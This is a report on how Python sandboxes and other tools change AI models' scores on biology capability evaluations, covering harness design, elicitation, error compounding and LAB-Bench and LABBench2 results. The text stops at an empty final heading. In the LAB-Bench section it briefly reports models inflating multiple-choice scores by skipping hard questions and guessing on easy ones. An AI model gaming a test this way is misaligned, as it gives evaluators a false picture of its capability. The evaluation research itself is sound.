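# Python sandboxes in language model capability evaluations: how tool access changes measured performance and what no-tool tests miss

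## What a Python sandbox adds to a capability test

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do at its best. Evaluators give a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude) a set of tasks, grade the answers and report a score. A propensity evaluation tests what a model usually does, or what it agrees to do. The same distinction appears in *Best Practice* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union.

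In the simplest capability evaluation, the model reads a question and writes an answer. Many evaluators now also let the model write and run programs, mostly in Python. The programs run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that executes the code and returns the output. Sandbox access may change the score substantially, even when the model and questions stay the same.

Developers and governments use capability test scores to decide how much protection a model needs. In *ABC-Bench*, a set of biology tasks for AI systems that use software tools, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) argue that biology benchmarks help determine when safeguards should come into force and whether existing ones work. AI companies have run the ABC-Bench tasks on their own models and cite them in model cards, the technical documents that accompany a release. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation,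 part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), assesses models for "dual-use" cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, meaning those useful for both good and harm (NIST, 2026). Some developers also commit in advance to risk thresholds, levels of dangerous capability that trigger stronger precautions. If a test makes a model look weaker than it is, the model may be released with too little protection. Overstating a model's capability can lead to extra safeguards that block biologists with ordinary questions.

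### One question, asked twice

A routine problem in molecular biology is working out how many times a restriction enzyme will cut a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that biologists often use to carry genes into bacteria. A restriction enzyme is a protein that cuts DNA wherever a particular short run of letters occurs, and EcoRI cuts at GAATTC. The model is given the plasmid's sequence, say 3,000 letters of A, C, G and T, and must answer how many times EcoRI will cut it.

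In a no-tool test, the model must answer in text without running code or looking anything up. It may reason at length first, going through the sequence section by section, but it must count without a program. The grader compares the final number with the answer key.

In a with-tools test, the model receives the same question as in a no-tool test, plus a description of the available tools. It can answer immediately or produce a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its input, in this case a few lines of Python. The model does not execute anything itself, as the UK government's AI Security Institute explains in *Custom Tools*, part of the documentation for Inspect, its open-source evaluation software. The harness, the software that gives the model prompts, tools and memory and limits its turns, runs the code in the sandbox and adds the output to the model's context.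 It then prompts the model again, and the model either makes another call or submits its answer.

Suppose the model's first call runs code to count GAATTC in a variable named `plasmid`, but the code never defines `plasmid`. Python stops with an error, and the harness returns the message to the model. The model then writes a second version that includes the sequence, which runs and prints 2.

The answer may still be wrong. A plasmid is a ring, and whoever writes its sequence down has to start somewhere, so one GAATTC may straddle the starting point, with half of it at the end of the text and half at the beginning. A third version copies the first five letters onto the end before counting:

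```
ring = plasmid + plasmid[:5]
print(ring.count("GAATTC"))
```

The program now prints 3, and the model submits 3. Python automatically reported the missing variable, but it didn't report the missing cut site because counting letters in a straight line is valid code. Correcting the count required knowledge of biology.

Real harnesses follow this loop with small differences that can affect whether an answer is right. In *Self-Evolve With a Reference* (2026), a paper on training models to use tools, each call gets 30 seconds and 1 GB of memory, and a request with a missing closing tag does not run. Only printed output comes back, so a program that computes the right count but doesn't print it returns nothing useful. Each call also starts from a blank state, so a model working on the plasmid would have to copy out all 3,000 letters for every attempt and could make a mistake each time. The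 harness for *IMProofBench* (2025), a benchmark of research-level mathematical proofs, also clears variables between calls but keeps files on disk, so a model could save the sequence once and reload it.

The AI Security Institute's documentation page *Sandboxing* separates expected errors, such as a program that overruns its time limit, from unexpected ones, such as a lost connection to the machine that hosts the sandbox. Inspect can report an expected error to the model so that the model can try again. An unexpected error ends the attempt at that question without being reported to the model.

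Evaluators isolate the code a model writes because they can't be sure beforehand what it will be. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the AI Security Institute, describes a design in which the harness runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it. Its protocol treats three kinds of restriction separately: which tools the model may use, how well the sandbox protects the host computer, and what the sandbox can reach over a network. An evaluator can therefore isolate the host completely while allowing internet access, so a reader can't tell from the word "sandbox" alone which restrictions were used.

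### What "with tools" can mean

Researchers in this field use the word "tools" loosely. In August 2025 NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, a report on a workshop with about 140 experts, noted that nobody had attempted a comprehensive taxonomy of the tools that AI systems use. Its own partial taxonomy lists internet search among the ways a model perceives its environment and sandboxed code interpreters among the ways it acts. Both often appear under one label in published scores. For biology, at least four set-ups need to be distinguished, and the plasmid question gives a different result in each.

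**A bare Python interpreter** runs code with little beyond what Python includes. Inspect's default sandbox is a standard Python installation with no network access, so a model cannot load or download a biology package. The interpreter in *Self-Evolve With a Reference* adds NumPy, SciPy and SymPy, packages for numerical work and algebra. Either interpreter is enough to count cut sites if the model supplies the recognition sequence and accounts for the DNA being circular.

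**An interpreter with bioinformatics libraries** adds packages for biological data. Biopython, a common one, includes a catalogue of restriction enzymes with their recognition sequences, and its search function has a setting for circular DNA. The model no longer needs to recall the recognition sequence GAATTC or write code to find sites that span the ends of the sequence string, but it does need to know that the function exists and that the setting matters. One ABC-Bench task, which asks for DNA fragments that will join into a longer sequence, uses a similar set-up, giving the model Python with Biopython and a command shell but no web search.

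A full terminal lets the model work much as a bioinformatician would at a command line, handling files, chaining programs together and querying biological databases, either from a local copy or over the network. *BixBench3* (2026), a benchmark of computational biology tasks on the scale of a research study, supplies Biopython, the sequencing data package pysam, a Java runtime and programs for analysing single cells. The model can install other packages that a method requires, and its instructions allow it to use other data from the web. This setup is excessive for a single count of cut sites, but it may be the minimum needed for raw sequencing data.

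Unlike a Python sandbox, web search retrieves text and need not compute anything. If the plasmid is a common commercial one, its supplier probably publishes a map with the EcoRI sites marked, and a model with search can read the answer from the map. The score from that run would be little evidence of the model's ability to count the sites.

A description of the sandbox often doesn't cover web search. In Inspect, the web search tool runs outside the sandbox, so switching off the sandbox's network does not switch off search, and "the sandbox had no internet access" does not mean "the model had no internet access". *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) gave its systems a command shell and file tools but no web, search or retrieval tools, and checked every transcript (the full record of a run) for signs of network use. *BioAgent Bench* (2026), another suite of bioinformatics tasks,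 confines each system to a sandboxed folder but leaves the internet available. Both could fairly report their scores as "with tools" despite this difference.

Even a single benchmark may mix set-ups. Liu and colleagues provide web search for only two of their three tasks, and one task also comes with BLAST+, a program that compares a DNA sequence with known ones. Some AI companies host a Python environment on their own servers, which *Standard Tools*, another page of the Inspect documentation, lists as a separate option. The company then chooses the packages, and the evaluator may not control their versions.

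Two with-tools scores are comparable only if the tool lists match, and even then the harnesses may differ. For this reason, *BioAgent Bench* does not compare language models directly and treats each result as the joint performance of a model and its harness. The International Network's July 2026 guidance does not resolve this problem, because it excludes tests of tool-using agents and refers evaluators elsewhere for issues such as sandbox configuration.

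### Allowing code and requiring it

In a with-tools test the sandbox is optional. The questions make sense without it, so evaluators can run them with and without the sandbox and calculate the difference in score. Inspect Evals' *LAB-Bench* page describes LAB-Bench as multiple-choice questions on practical biology research, including the handling of DNA and protein sequences. It suits this comparison because a model can pick an option with or without running code. Even with the sandbox available, a model may answer some questions without code, and evaluators have to check the transcripts to count them.

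A code-required task is one that the model cannot complete or submit without writing and running code. *BixBench3* requires output files from an end-to-end analysis, which a model confined to text cannot produce. The robot task in ABC-Bench is a borderline case. The model must write a Python script that makes a laboratory robot join pieces of DNA by a standard method, moving small volumes of liquid between wells. The grader runs the script in simulation and checks the volumes, the equipment and the order of steps. In principle, a model could write the script without running it and submit it as text. But the task is designed for the model to test drafts in the manufacturer's simulator, and removing that step would make it a different and harder test.

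When Liu and colleagues ran this task in a laboratory, a person did part of what the harness does: they tried to load the model's script onto a real robot, copied any error message back to the model word for word, and asked for a revision. Most errors involved details such as the software's exact name for a particular plastic plate, and the model fixed them in one revision once it had the message.

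Tasks that require code have no natural no-tool score, so evaluators cannot use them to measure how many percentage points a sandbox adds. Unlike multiple-choice questions, they can show that a model is able to do a piece of computational work from start to finish. A report that averages the two kinds of task, or presents results from one as results from the other, will mislead readers about both.

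### Elicitation, and what a failure is worth

A model rarely shows its full ability on the first try with a plain prompt, so testers use techniques known as elicitation to bring out more of it. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the AI Security Institute, lists several, including giving the model access to a command line, a Python interpreter or the internet, prompting it to break a task into parts, generating several answers and keeping the best, and having copies of the model criticise one another. According to research the Institute cites, elicitation can improve performance as much as using five to twenty times more computing power in training. That range is for elicitation techniques in general, not for a Python sandbox alone.

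Elicitation matters so much because success is stronger evidence about a model's capability than failure. If a model counts the cut sites correctly on fifty unfamiliar plasmids, it can count cut sites, unless the answers leaked, for example through a file left in the sandbox. If it fails, the evaluator has learned only that it failed with this prompt, these tools and this turn limit. Biopython may have been missing, the program may have run out of time, or the grader may have accepted only "3" when the model wrote "three sites". The model or its provider's filter may also have refused the request, which many graders would record as a wrong answer.

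Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns that when a leading model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the task itself is usually broken. In one example, a task asked for a script without saying where to save it, but the grading code looked for the file in one particular place, so an agent could follow the instructions correctly and still fail.

Evaluators can make failed runs more informative. Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution for each task, a known answer that passes every check, to prove that the task is solvable. Reading the transcripts of failed runs helps show whether the model misunderstood the biology or the sandbox lacked a package. A model that still fails after repeated attempts in a working sandbox probably lacks the ability, at least for now, but some doubt remains because another team may find a better set-up.

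If evaluators repeatedly adjust the prompt on the same questions they later score, the result will overstate the model's ability. The International Network therefore tells them to tune on one set of questions and report results on another.

How hard testers should push a model depends on whose use of it the test is meant to represent. The AI Security Institute points out that malicious users differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and the computing resources they can afford. Running a Python script takes very little of any of these, while maintaining a specialised set of bioinformatics programs takes rather more. Anyone comparing scores with and without a sandbox therefore needs to establish how much the score changes when the same model can run code on the same questions, and which score people should rely on when they judge how dangerous the model is.

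## Why running code gets more answers right

A language model that answers in text has to carry out every step of a calculation itself, writing a small piece at a time. Each piece has some chance of being wrong. This hardly matters in a short calculation, but the chance of at least one error grows as the calculation gets longer.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a model has to copy out the 3,000-base plasmid from the restriction enzyme question and gets each base right 99.9% of the time. Suppose it could instead write a script for the job, and that its scripts are right 95% of the time. Both percentages are assumptions, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. If errors at different bases are independent, the chance of a perfect copy is

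```
0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05
```

or about one in twenty. A correct script handles 3,000 bases as well as it handles 30, so its success rate stays at 95% however long the sequence gets. The two methods break even at the length n where 0.999^n equals 0.95:

```
n = ln 0.95 / ln 0.999 ≈ 51
```

Below about 51 bases, the model does better to copy by hand, because the script's 5% risk of a bug is higher than the risk of a copying error. Above that length, the script is more reliable, and its advantage grows with length. This threshold depends heavily on the assumed copying accuracy. At 99.99% per base, it rises to about 513 bases, and the model copies the whole 3,000-base plasmid correctly 74% of the time. To match the script at that length, the model could make only one error in roughly 58,000 bases.

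Some questions can be answered correctly despite a mistake in the sequence. A wrong letter far from any GAATTC usually doesn't change the count of EcoRI sites, whereas writing out the complementary strand requires every base to be right. The script's 95% also depends on the harness supplying the sequence as a file. If the model has to type the plasmid sequence into its code, its chance of copying it correctly is again one in twenty.

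Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) give the general formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the longest task it completes with probability s has about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. The formula assumes that p stays constant and that the model never corrects itself. They also tested real models, giving them a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers. Each turn named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. But the best model in that experiment, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns when it answered without writing out its working.

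Its accuracy per step also fell as the task went on. When the researchers planted more errors in a model's earlier answers, it made more errors later, so the constant-rate formula overestimates such models' accuracy. Reasoning models, which developers train to write out long working before answering, did much better. The Qwen3 reasoning models did not get worse after planted errors, and OpenAI's GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in one go with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

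If GPT-5's errors were evenly spread, 2,176 steps at 80% would mean one error in about 9,800 steps. That is roughly a tenth of the error rate in the plasmid example, at 99.9% accuracy. The figure doesn't transfer directly from adding numbers to copying DNA, but it suggests that the number of steps beyond which running code is more accurate has been rising, and these models date from 2025. However, *LEAD* (2026) still describes accuracy degrading rapidly over long sequences of simple steps.

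### Why DNA is awkward to read

Before text reaches a language model, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, chunks that often hold several characters, and replaces each with a number. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, merges characters that often occur together, and the tokens used by general-purpose models were derived mostly from ordinary language. The DNA sequence GAATTC might reach the model as GA, ATT and C in one place, while elsewhere its first letter might be joined to the end of the previous token. The model has to have learned which letters each number stands for, whereas Python's `count` function works directly on the letters.

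*DNACHUNKER* (2026) measured the effect for models built for DNA. Byte-pair encoding split nearly every motif, a short sequence with a biological function, across two or three tokens. It averaged 2.47 tokens per motif, statistically no different from cutting the sequence into fixed blocks of six letters. General chat models use other tokenizers, so the number may differ for them. *PhageBench* (2026), which tests chat models on the genomes of viruses that infect bacteria, suggests putting spaces between the bases so that each becomes its own token.

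Reasoning models can also handle letters without running code, though more crudely, by spelling everything out. In *SubTokenTest*, Hou, Hu and Zhang (2026) asked models to write complementary DNA and RNA strands and to convert between one-letter and three-letter protein codes. The prompts supplied the pairing rules, so the questions tested almost nothing but the handling of letters. Without tools, GPT-4 got 32% exactly right using an average of 55 tokens per question, while GPT-5 got 97% using 2,358. Cutting the reasoning effort of another OpenAI model, o4-mini, from high to low reduced its score from 98% to 86%.

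Extra reasoning helped only up to a point. On sequences of 20 characters, a small reasoning model's performance peaked at around 2,000 tokens of reasoning and then got worse. Spelling out a sequence avoids the token problem, but it also creates a long series of steps, each of which can go wrong, so errors compound.

Tokenization may explain less of models' trouble with counting than is often assumed. In *CharBench* (2025), accuracy on counting questions correlated more strongly with the number of times the character occurred than with any property of the tokens, as one would expect if the main difficulty were keeping a long count. Whatever the cause, models do lose track of long sequences. *GenomeQA* (2026) examined 200 wrong answers by Gemini 3 Pro, and in some of them the model cited a motif that was not in the sequence.

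### Writing a program and running it

A language model can write its reasoning as a program and leave the calculation to an interpreter. *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2026) credits this idea to two papers from 2022 and 2023, *Program of Thoughts Prompting* by Chen and colleagues and *PAL* by Gao and colleagues.

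With a Python sandbox, a model writes its solution as code and an interpreter runs it, so a higher score is hard to explain. The interpreter may help because it carries out the steps without mistakes. Or writing code may make the model set out the problem more carefully, which would help even if nobody ran the program.

Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, separated the two explanations by adding a condition between reasoning in words and running code. In the natural-language condition, the prompt forbade code and the model reasoned in words. In the simulation condition, the model wrote a Python program and then worked out in text what it would return. In the execution condition, a Python interpreter ran the same program. The test set had 1,113 problems across 40 kinds of task, including arithmetic, sorting, text matching, route-finding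 and optimisation. Six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each attempted every problem three times.

Natural-language reasoning scored 17.21%, simulation 17.37% and execution 48.84%. Writing the program without running it gained 0.15 percentage points (pp), with a 95% confidence interval from −0.30 to +0.61, which is indistinguishable from zero. Execution beat natural-language reasoning by 31.6 pp. The interpreter ran each program once and the model never saw the result, so the gain did not come from debugging or second attempts. Execution scored highest for all six models, and the gap widened as the problems got harder.

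A second experiment tested whether a program leaves out useful information that reasoning in words would contain. Models translated their programs back into prose and then answered the questions with that prose provided. In the main comparison, the translated programs helped about as much as the models' own reasoning, and the difference was not statistically significant. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39.0% with the question alone, 52.0% with the translated program and 56.5% with its own reasoning. Haiku's own reasoning also scored higher in every variation of the translation prompt, so a program may leave out a little useful information, and it doesn't seem to add much beyond reasoning in words until it is run.

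Tong and colleagues also worked out when execution should win. Let C be the event that the program, when run, gives the right answer. Let e be the chance that the model simulates a correct program wrongly, and r the chance that it reaches the right answer even though the program fails. Execution goes wrong only when the program does, so its error rate is P(not C). Simulation goes wrong when the model botches a good program or fails to rescue a bad one:

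```
P(C) × e  +  P(not C) × (1 − r)
```

Subtracting execution's error rate from simulation's leaves

```
P(C) × e  −  P(not C) × r
```

and execution wins whenever this is positive. The first term counts the right answers that the model loses by tracing a program by hand. The second counts those it saves because it noticed, or happened to avoid, a mistake in the program. In the experiment the first came to 33.08% of all attempts and the second to 1.61%, and the difference is the 31.47 pp by which execution beat simulation. Since programs were right 48.84% of the time, the models went wrong on about two-thirds of the correct programs they traced. They rescued about 3% of the failing ones. Even that 3% may be generous, because a model can ignore its program and answer the question directly.

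The plasmid example fits the same formula. Let q be the chance of a perfect copy by hand, 0.999^n, and assume it doesn't depend on whether the script has a bug. Then e is 1 − q, r is q, and the difference is 0.95(1 − q) − 0.05q, which simplifies to 0.95 − q. Code scores higher once q drops below 0.95, at about 51 bases, as before. By the same formula, if a model often writes faulty programs for a type of question that it can answer well in words, forcing it to rely on code will lower its score.

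The averages hide large differences between tasks. Execution scored 39 percentage points higher than simulation on short arithmetic, but only 2.5 points higher on a group of simple selection and text-matching tasks. No condition produced any correct answers on ten of the 40 tasks. Those ten include sorting, which takes one line of Python, so the answer format or the task description probably caused these failures. They would have lowered all three averages without favouring any condition.

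A more serious doubt is whether the result holds for stronger models. Tong and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on a subset of 350 problems. GPT-5.4 scored 42.6% in natural language and 54.0% with execution, a much smaller gain than in the main experiment. Opus 4.6 scored 52.7% in natural language, 73.4% with simulation and 77.5% with execution, but these scores cover very different numbers of problems. Its execution score includes only 138 of the 350 problems, while its natural language score includes 330. If every missing answer counted as wrong, Opus 4.6 would have 174 right answers in natural language and 107 with execution, reversing the order, while GPT-5.4 would still gain about 7 percentage points with execution. The main result is solid for the six smaller models, but this experiment is only weak evidence that it extends to leading models.

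### A test of longer calculations

*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) provides better evidence about leading models. "OOD" stands for "out of distribution", meaning unlike the training data. The researchers built a puzzle whose length they could control without changing the basic operation.

Each puzzle has a hidden rule that turns a row of zeros and ones into a single output, 0 or 1. The rule is a list of terms. Each term covers three of twelve positions in the row and equals 1 if all three hold a 1. Every row has switches that turn individual terms on or off, and the output is 1 if an odd number of the switched-on terms equal 1. The model gets the first part of the list and 32 example rows with their outputs, and must name the three positions in the next term. There are 220 ways to pick three positions from twelve, so a random guess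 succeeds about 0.5% of the time.

To find the missing term, the model works out what the known terms contribute to each row and cancels that from the output. The remainder comes from the missing term alone, so the three positions that term uses must hold a 1 in every row where the remainder is 1. A short program can do all this, but by hand it takes around 2,000 separate checks, with 127 known terms and about half of them switched on in each row. The researchers chose the terms at random and balanced the examples so that a model could not guess the answer from simple patterns.

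They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at high reasoning effort, with and without the company's own code tool:

| Known terms | Model | Correct without tools | Correct with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 15 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 |
| 127 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
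| 255 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 |
| 255 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Four more of Sol's with-tools requests at 255 terms failed because the server was overloaded. Counting them as wrong gives 88% correct, still far above 1%. Both models could solve short versions of the puzzle without tools, so they clearly had a method that worked, but they couldn't carry it through a few thousand checks unaided.

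The accuracy of smaller models collapsed on shorter lists. Without tools, four versions of Qwen3 with 4 billion or 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) were all near chance by 31 terms. When the models could run code for up to ten rounds, the two reasoning versions kept high accuracy. The two non-reasoning versions did better than they had without tools, but their accuracy still fell as the list got longer.

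The tool may have helped because it gave the model more turns, or because seeing a program guided the model's reasoning. To check, Koplow and colleagues took cases in which a model had just solved a 31-term step with code. They left the working program and its output in the conversation, told the model it could not run any more code, and gave it the next step with an initial answer and up to three revisions. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning model went from 0.2% correct on its first answer to 0% after revising, the 30-billion-parameter one stayed at 0.4%, and neither did better than random guessing would have.

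The researchers also varied how many times a model could run code. At 127 terms, the 30-billion-parameter model often needed only one run. The 4-billion-parameter model frequently got its first program wrong and had to revise and rerun it several times before it solved the puzzle reliably. A turn limit that is high enough for a strong model could therefore make a weaker one look worse than it is. At 31 terms, using the tool raised total token use by at most about 35%, and the 30-billion-parameter models often used fewer tokens with the tool than without it, so the tool's advantage didn't come from more computation.

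The experiment with execution switched off covered only the two small models, and a leading model might trace a program further without running it. The puzzle is also an extreme case, because almost all of its difficulty comes from the length of the calculation. Running code would help much less with a biology question that depends on knowing which enzyme to use.

### The other things a sandbox provides

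Exact calculation is the benefit with the strongest support, because both of these experiments isolate it. It doesn't prevent other kinds of mistake. *From Proof to Program* (2025) found that on competition mathematics, using code shifted the remaining errors from arithmetic towards logic and assumptions.

Feedback from the interpreter is a separate benefit. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026), variables and imports persist between calls, so the model can also build on earlier results. The small Qwen3 model that needed several cycles is direct evidence that feedback helps, at least for weaker models. Error messages don't reveal every mistake, though. In Tong and colleagues' main experiment, 70% of the failed programs ran without an error but returned a wrong answer, like the plasmid script that missed the site across the starting point. The other 30% had a syntax error,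 crashed or ran out of time, like the first plasmid script, which had an undefined variable.

To catch a silent mistake, a model has to check its answer. It might compute the lengths of the DNA fragments that EcoRI produces and confirm that they add up to 3,000, or count the sites again by another method. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues found that models that reason better with code also check intermediate results and abandon failed attempts more often, but this is only a correlation, and better models might do more of everything. The researchers then trained three models on examples rich in these habits, and two improved. This is somewhat stronger evidence, but the training taught several habits together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of checking.

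Code also lets a model search far more candidates than it could write out. A biologist choosing primers, the short pieces of DNA that mark the ends of a stretch to copy, may have thousands of possible pairs to compare for melting temperature and unwanted matches. The closest evidence comes from the hardest optimisation problems in Tong and colleagues' set, such as finding the shortest tour through a group of cities. Running code raised accuracy on these problems from 16.8% to 69.7%, the largest gain of any group. The sandbox included PuLP, a Python package for optimisation, so some of the gain may come from the library rather than from brute search.

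The evidence is thinnest for files too long to fit in the prompt. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) gave models a command that returned every occurrence of a pattern in their input, and models trained on small logic problems could then solve much larger ones, with up to 1,000 linked parts. But these were recurrent models, which compress their input into a fixed amount of memory, and they had been trained for the task, so they are a poor guide to how a chat model with a terminal would perform. The practical advantage of tools hardly needs testing, though. *PhageBench* limits its genomes to 50,000 bases, partly because of how much text current models can take in, and raw sequencing files are often gigabytes in size. A model without tools can't read such a file at all, while a program can go through it line by line and print only the few numbers the model needs.

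## Biology benchmark scores with and without tools

Several groups have published biology scores for models with and without tools. Most enabled web search and code together, so their results isolate Python's contribution less well than the puzzle experiments do. The results still show which kinds of biology question depend on tools.

### LAB-Bench: humans had software, models did not

In July 2024, FutureHouse, a research organisation that aims to automate science, released LAB-Bench, a set of 2,457 multiple-choice questions in eight categories, and compared the models' answers with those of human biologists. The comparison was uneven because the models had no tools, while the humans could use any software they had except AI chat, as Rodriques (2024) explained in the benchmark's announcement, *LAB-Bench*. A biologist answering a question like the EcoRI one could paste the sequence into a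 DNA program and read off the answer.

The models did much worse than the humans on almost every task. Rodriques attributed part of the gap to missing tools. He expected the right tools to bring significant gains in searching the literature, querying databases, reading supplementary files and handling DNA and protein sequences. But missing tools couldn't explain the whole gap, because most models also fell well short on figures, tables and laboratory protocols, which need no tools.

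The hardest part of LAB-Bench was its 41 Cloning Scenarios. Cloning means inserting a piece of DNA into a carrier, such as a plasmid, so that cells will copy it. Each scenario takes several steps, and FutureHouse expected a trained molecular biologist to need at least ten minutes to solve one. Rodriques thought high accuracy on these questions would probably be enough to show that a model was useful to molecular biologists.

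In a 2025 preprint, Justen tested 27 models on eight biology benchmarks. Without tools, the best of them beat the reported expert score on the Cloning Scenarios, so the lack of tools did not always hide a model's ability to solve these problems. Justen did not give the models a sandbox, so it is unknown how much better they would have done with one.

The human score was easy to beat, though, because FutureHouse's testers often decided that a Cloning Scenario wasn't worth their time. Rodriques warned that the baseline might be unreasonably low for trained molecular biologists. The multiple-choice format also inflated the models' scores. In 2024, some models did better than chance on the questions they attempted by declining the hard ones and guessing at the easier ones, even though they couldn't work out any of the answers.

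### What LABBench2 asks for

*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), the successor to LAB-Bench, drops the multiple-choice options and sets 1,912 tasks with open answers. In many of them, the model must find the relevant paper, record or sequence itself. Accuracy was 26% to 46% lower than on the matching parts of LAB-Bench, depending on the model and the kind of task.

The table lists the best score for each family of tasks, taken from Edison Scientific's public *LABBench2* leaderboard, which covers five to eight models per family. The leaderboard has no column for whether a family's top model used tools.

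| Family | What the model must do | Tasks | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LitQA3 | Find a research paper and answer from its full text | 168 | 85.1% |
| PatentQA | Find a patent and answer from it | 121 | 90.9% |
| TrialQA | Find a clinical trial and answer from it | 120 | 93.3% |
| SourceQuality | Explain why experts excluded a study from a review | 150 | 90.0% |
| SuppQA2 | Answer from a paper's supplementary files | 125 | 36.8% |
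| DbQA2 | Look up a fact in a biological database | 86 | 45.3% |
| FigQA2 | Find a paper and read one of its figures | 101 | 42.6% |
| TableQA2 | Find a paper and read one of its tables | 100 | 70.0% |
| ProtocolQA2 | Find the error planted in a laboratory protocol | 125 | 61.6% |
| SeqQA2 | Analyse or design DNA and protein sequences | 400 | 44.2% |
| CloningQA | Design a complete cloning procedure | 14 | 35.7% |

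FigQA2 and TableQA2 each have two more versions, in which the model gets either the whole paper or just an image of the figure or table. Counting those separately gives 15 sub-benchmarks.

An answer key is not enough to grade the sequence tasks. Many different pairs of primers can copy the same stretch of DNA, so a correct design may differ from any the question writer had in mind. Laurent and colleagues therefore wrote a verifier function for each kind of SeqQA2 task that checks whether the answer works. For primers, the verifier simulates the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies the DNA between two primers, to work out what the model's primers would copy.

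CloningQA has a more elaborate verifier. The model must choose or design every piece of DNA and every enzyme, then set out all the steps. Some tasks require cutting DNA with restriction enzymes and rejoining it. Others use Gibson assembly, which joins pieces whose ends overlap, or Golden Gate assembly, which relies on enzymes that cut beside the sequence they recognise. The model writes its plan in a small formal language, and the verifier checks each component and then simulates the procedure. A plan fails if it would produce the wrong DNA, however plausible it looks, or if a formatting mistake stops the verifier from reading it.

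CloningQA has only 14 tasks, so its scores are very imprecise. The best score, 35.7%, equals five correct out of 14, with a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 65%. A June 2026 version of Edison Scientific's *LabBench2* leaderboard puts a different model first with 42.9%, or six out of 14. The June version also has a different leader on SeqQA2, with 52.5%, although both versions list the same number of runs. Edison Scientific may have changed how it averages the runs.

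### How much tools raised the average

Laurent and colleagues ran leading models without tools and then with the tools available to them, mainly web search and code execution. The leaderboard gives both averages for five models:

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 34.5% | 60.9% | 26.4 pp |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 38.2% | 58.3% | 20.1 pp |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 40.4% | 56.4% | 16.0 pp |
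| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.9% | 51.9% | 17.0 pp |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.5% | 47.1% | 14.6 pp |

All five models improved a great deal with tools, and their ranking changed. GPT-5.2 rose from fourth to first. Someone who saw only the no-tool scores would have picked Gemini 3 Pro as the strongest model for biology research.

Edison Scientific labels the with-tools runs "Tools + high", which suggests that the models also reasoned at a higher effort setting, so the gains probably don't come from tools alone. In the sequence-conversion experiments described earlier, cutting effort from high to low lowered one OpenAI model's score by 12 pp. The leaderboard doesn't show how much of each gain comes from effort.

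A smaller problem is that the averages don't all cover the same sub-benchmarks. The with-tools averages leave out one of the 15, while all the no-tool averages except Opus 4.5's include every one. If GPT-5.2 had scored zero without tools on the missing sub-benchmark, its no-tool average over the other 14 would be 37.0%, and the gain from tools would still be 23.9 percentage points. Any higher score on the missing one would make that gain larger.

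Python probably accounts for only a small part of the gains in these averages. SeqQA2 and CloningQA are the two families that consist of sequence work, and each counts for one-fourteenth of a with-tools average. Raising both scores from 0% to 100% would add 14.3 pp, less than the smallest gain in the table. Given their actual best scores, they could have added at most 6 or 7 pp together. The rest came from other families, where web search and extra reasoning are more likely causes, although code can help there too, for example by opening a spreadsheet.

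### Finding the document, and then reading it

Tools helped substantially on LitQA3, PatentQA and TrialQA. The design of the questions more or less guarantees this. Laurent and colleagues told the question writers that each answer should be available from only one source, and reviewers checked for it. Without search, a model must have memorised the detail from that source, so its score mainly tests memory. A large gain with search is evidence that the model can find and read the sources, but doesn't imply that it reasons any better about biology.

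Search also raised scores on questions about supplementary files, but these scores stayed far below those on the main text of papers. The best result on SuppQA2 is 36.8%, compared with 85.1% on LitQA3. Laurent and colleagues suspect that supplements are harder because their formats vary between papers, such as a PDF for one and a folder of spreadsheets for another.

GPT-5.2 has the top score on all three versions of FigQA2. It scored 66.3% when given the figure as an image, 64.4% when given the whole paper, and 42.6% when it also had to find the paper. Having to pick out the right figure from a long document lowered its score by about 2 percentage points, and having to locate the document lowered it by another 22. The best scores on tables fall in the same order, at 95.0%, 88.0% and 70.0%, though a different model leads each version.

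Database questions stayed hard even with tools. To choose the databases, Laurent and colleagues had a language model analyse where the data in 1,000 recent biology preprints came from or was deposited. They then added suggestions from experts, for a total of 43 data sources across 86 questions. A model has to work out how each database organises its records, distinguish between entries with similar names and extract one precise value. It may also need an exact identifier that a search engine won't supply.

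The best score on DbQA2 is 45.3%. The set-up may explain part of the difficulty, because a model can query a database from Python only if its sandbox has a network connection. With search alone, it can find a record only if the record appears on an ordinary web page. Laurent and colleagues treat access to specialised data as a missing skill that developers should work on, but a model could equally score low because its connection was inadequate.

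### Sequences and cloning

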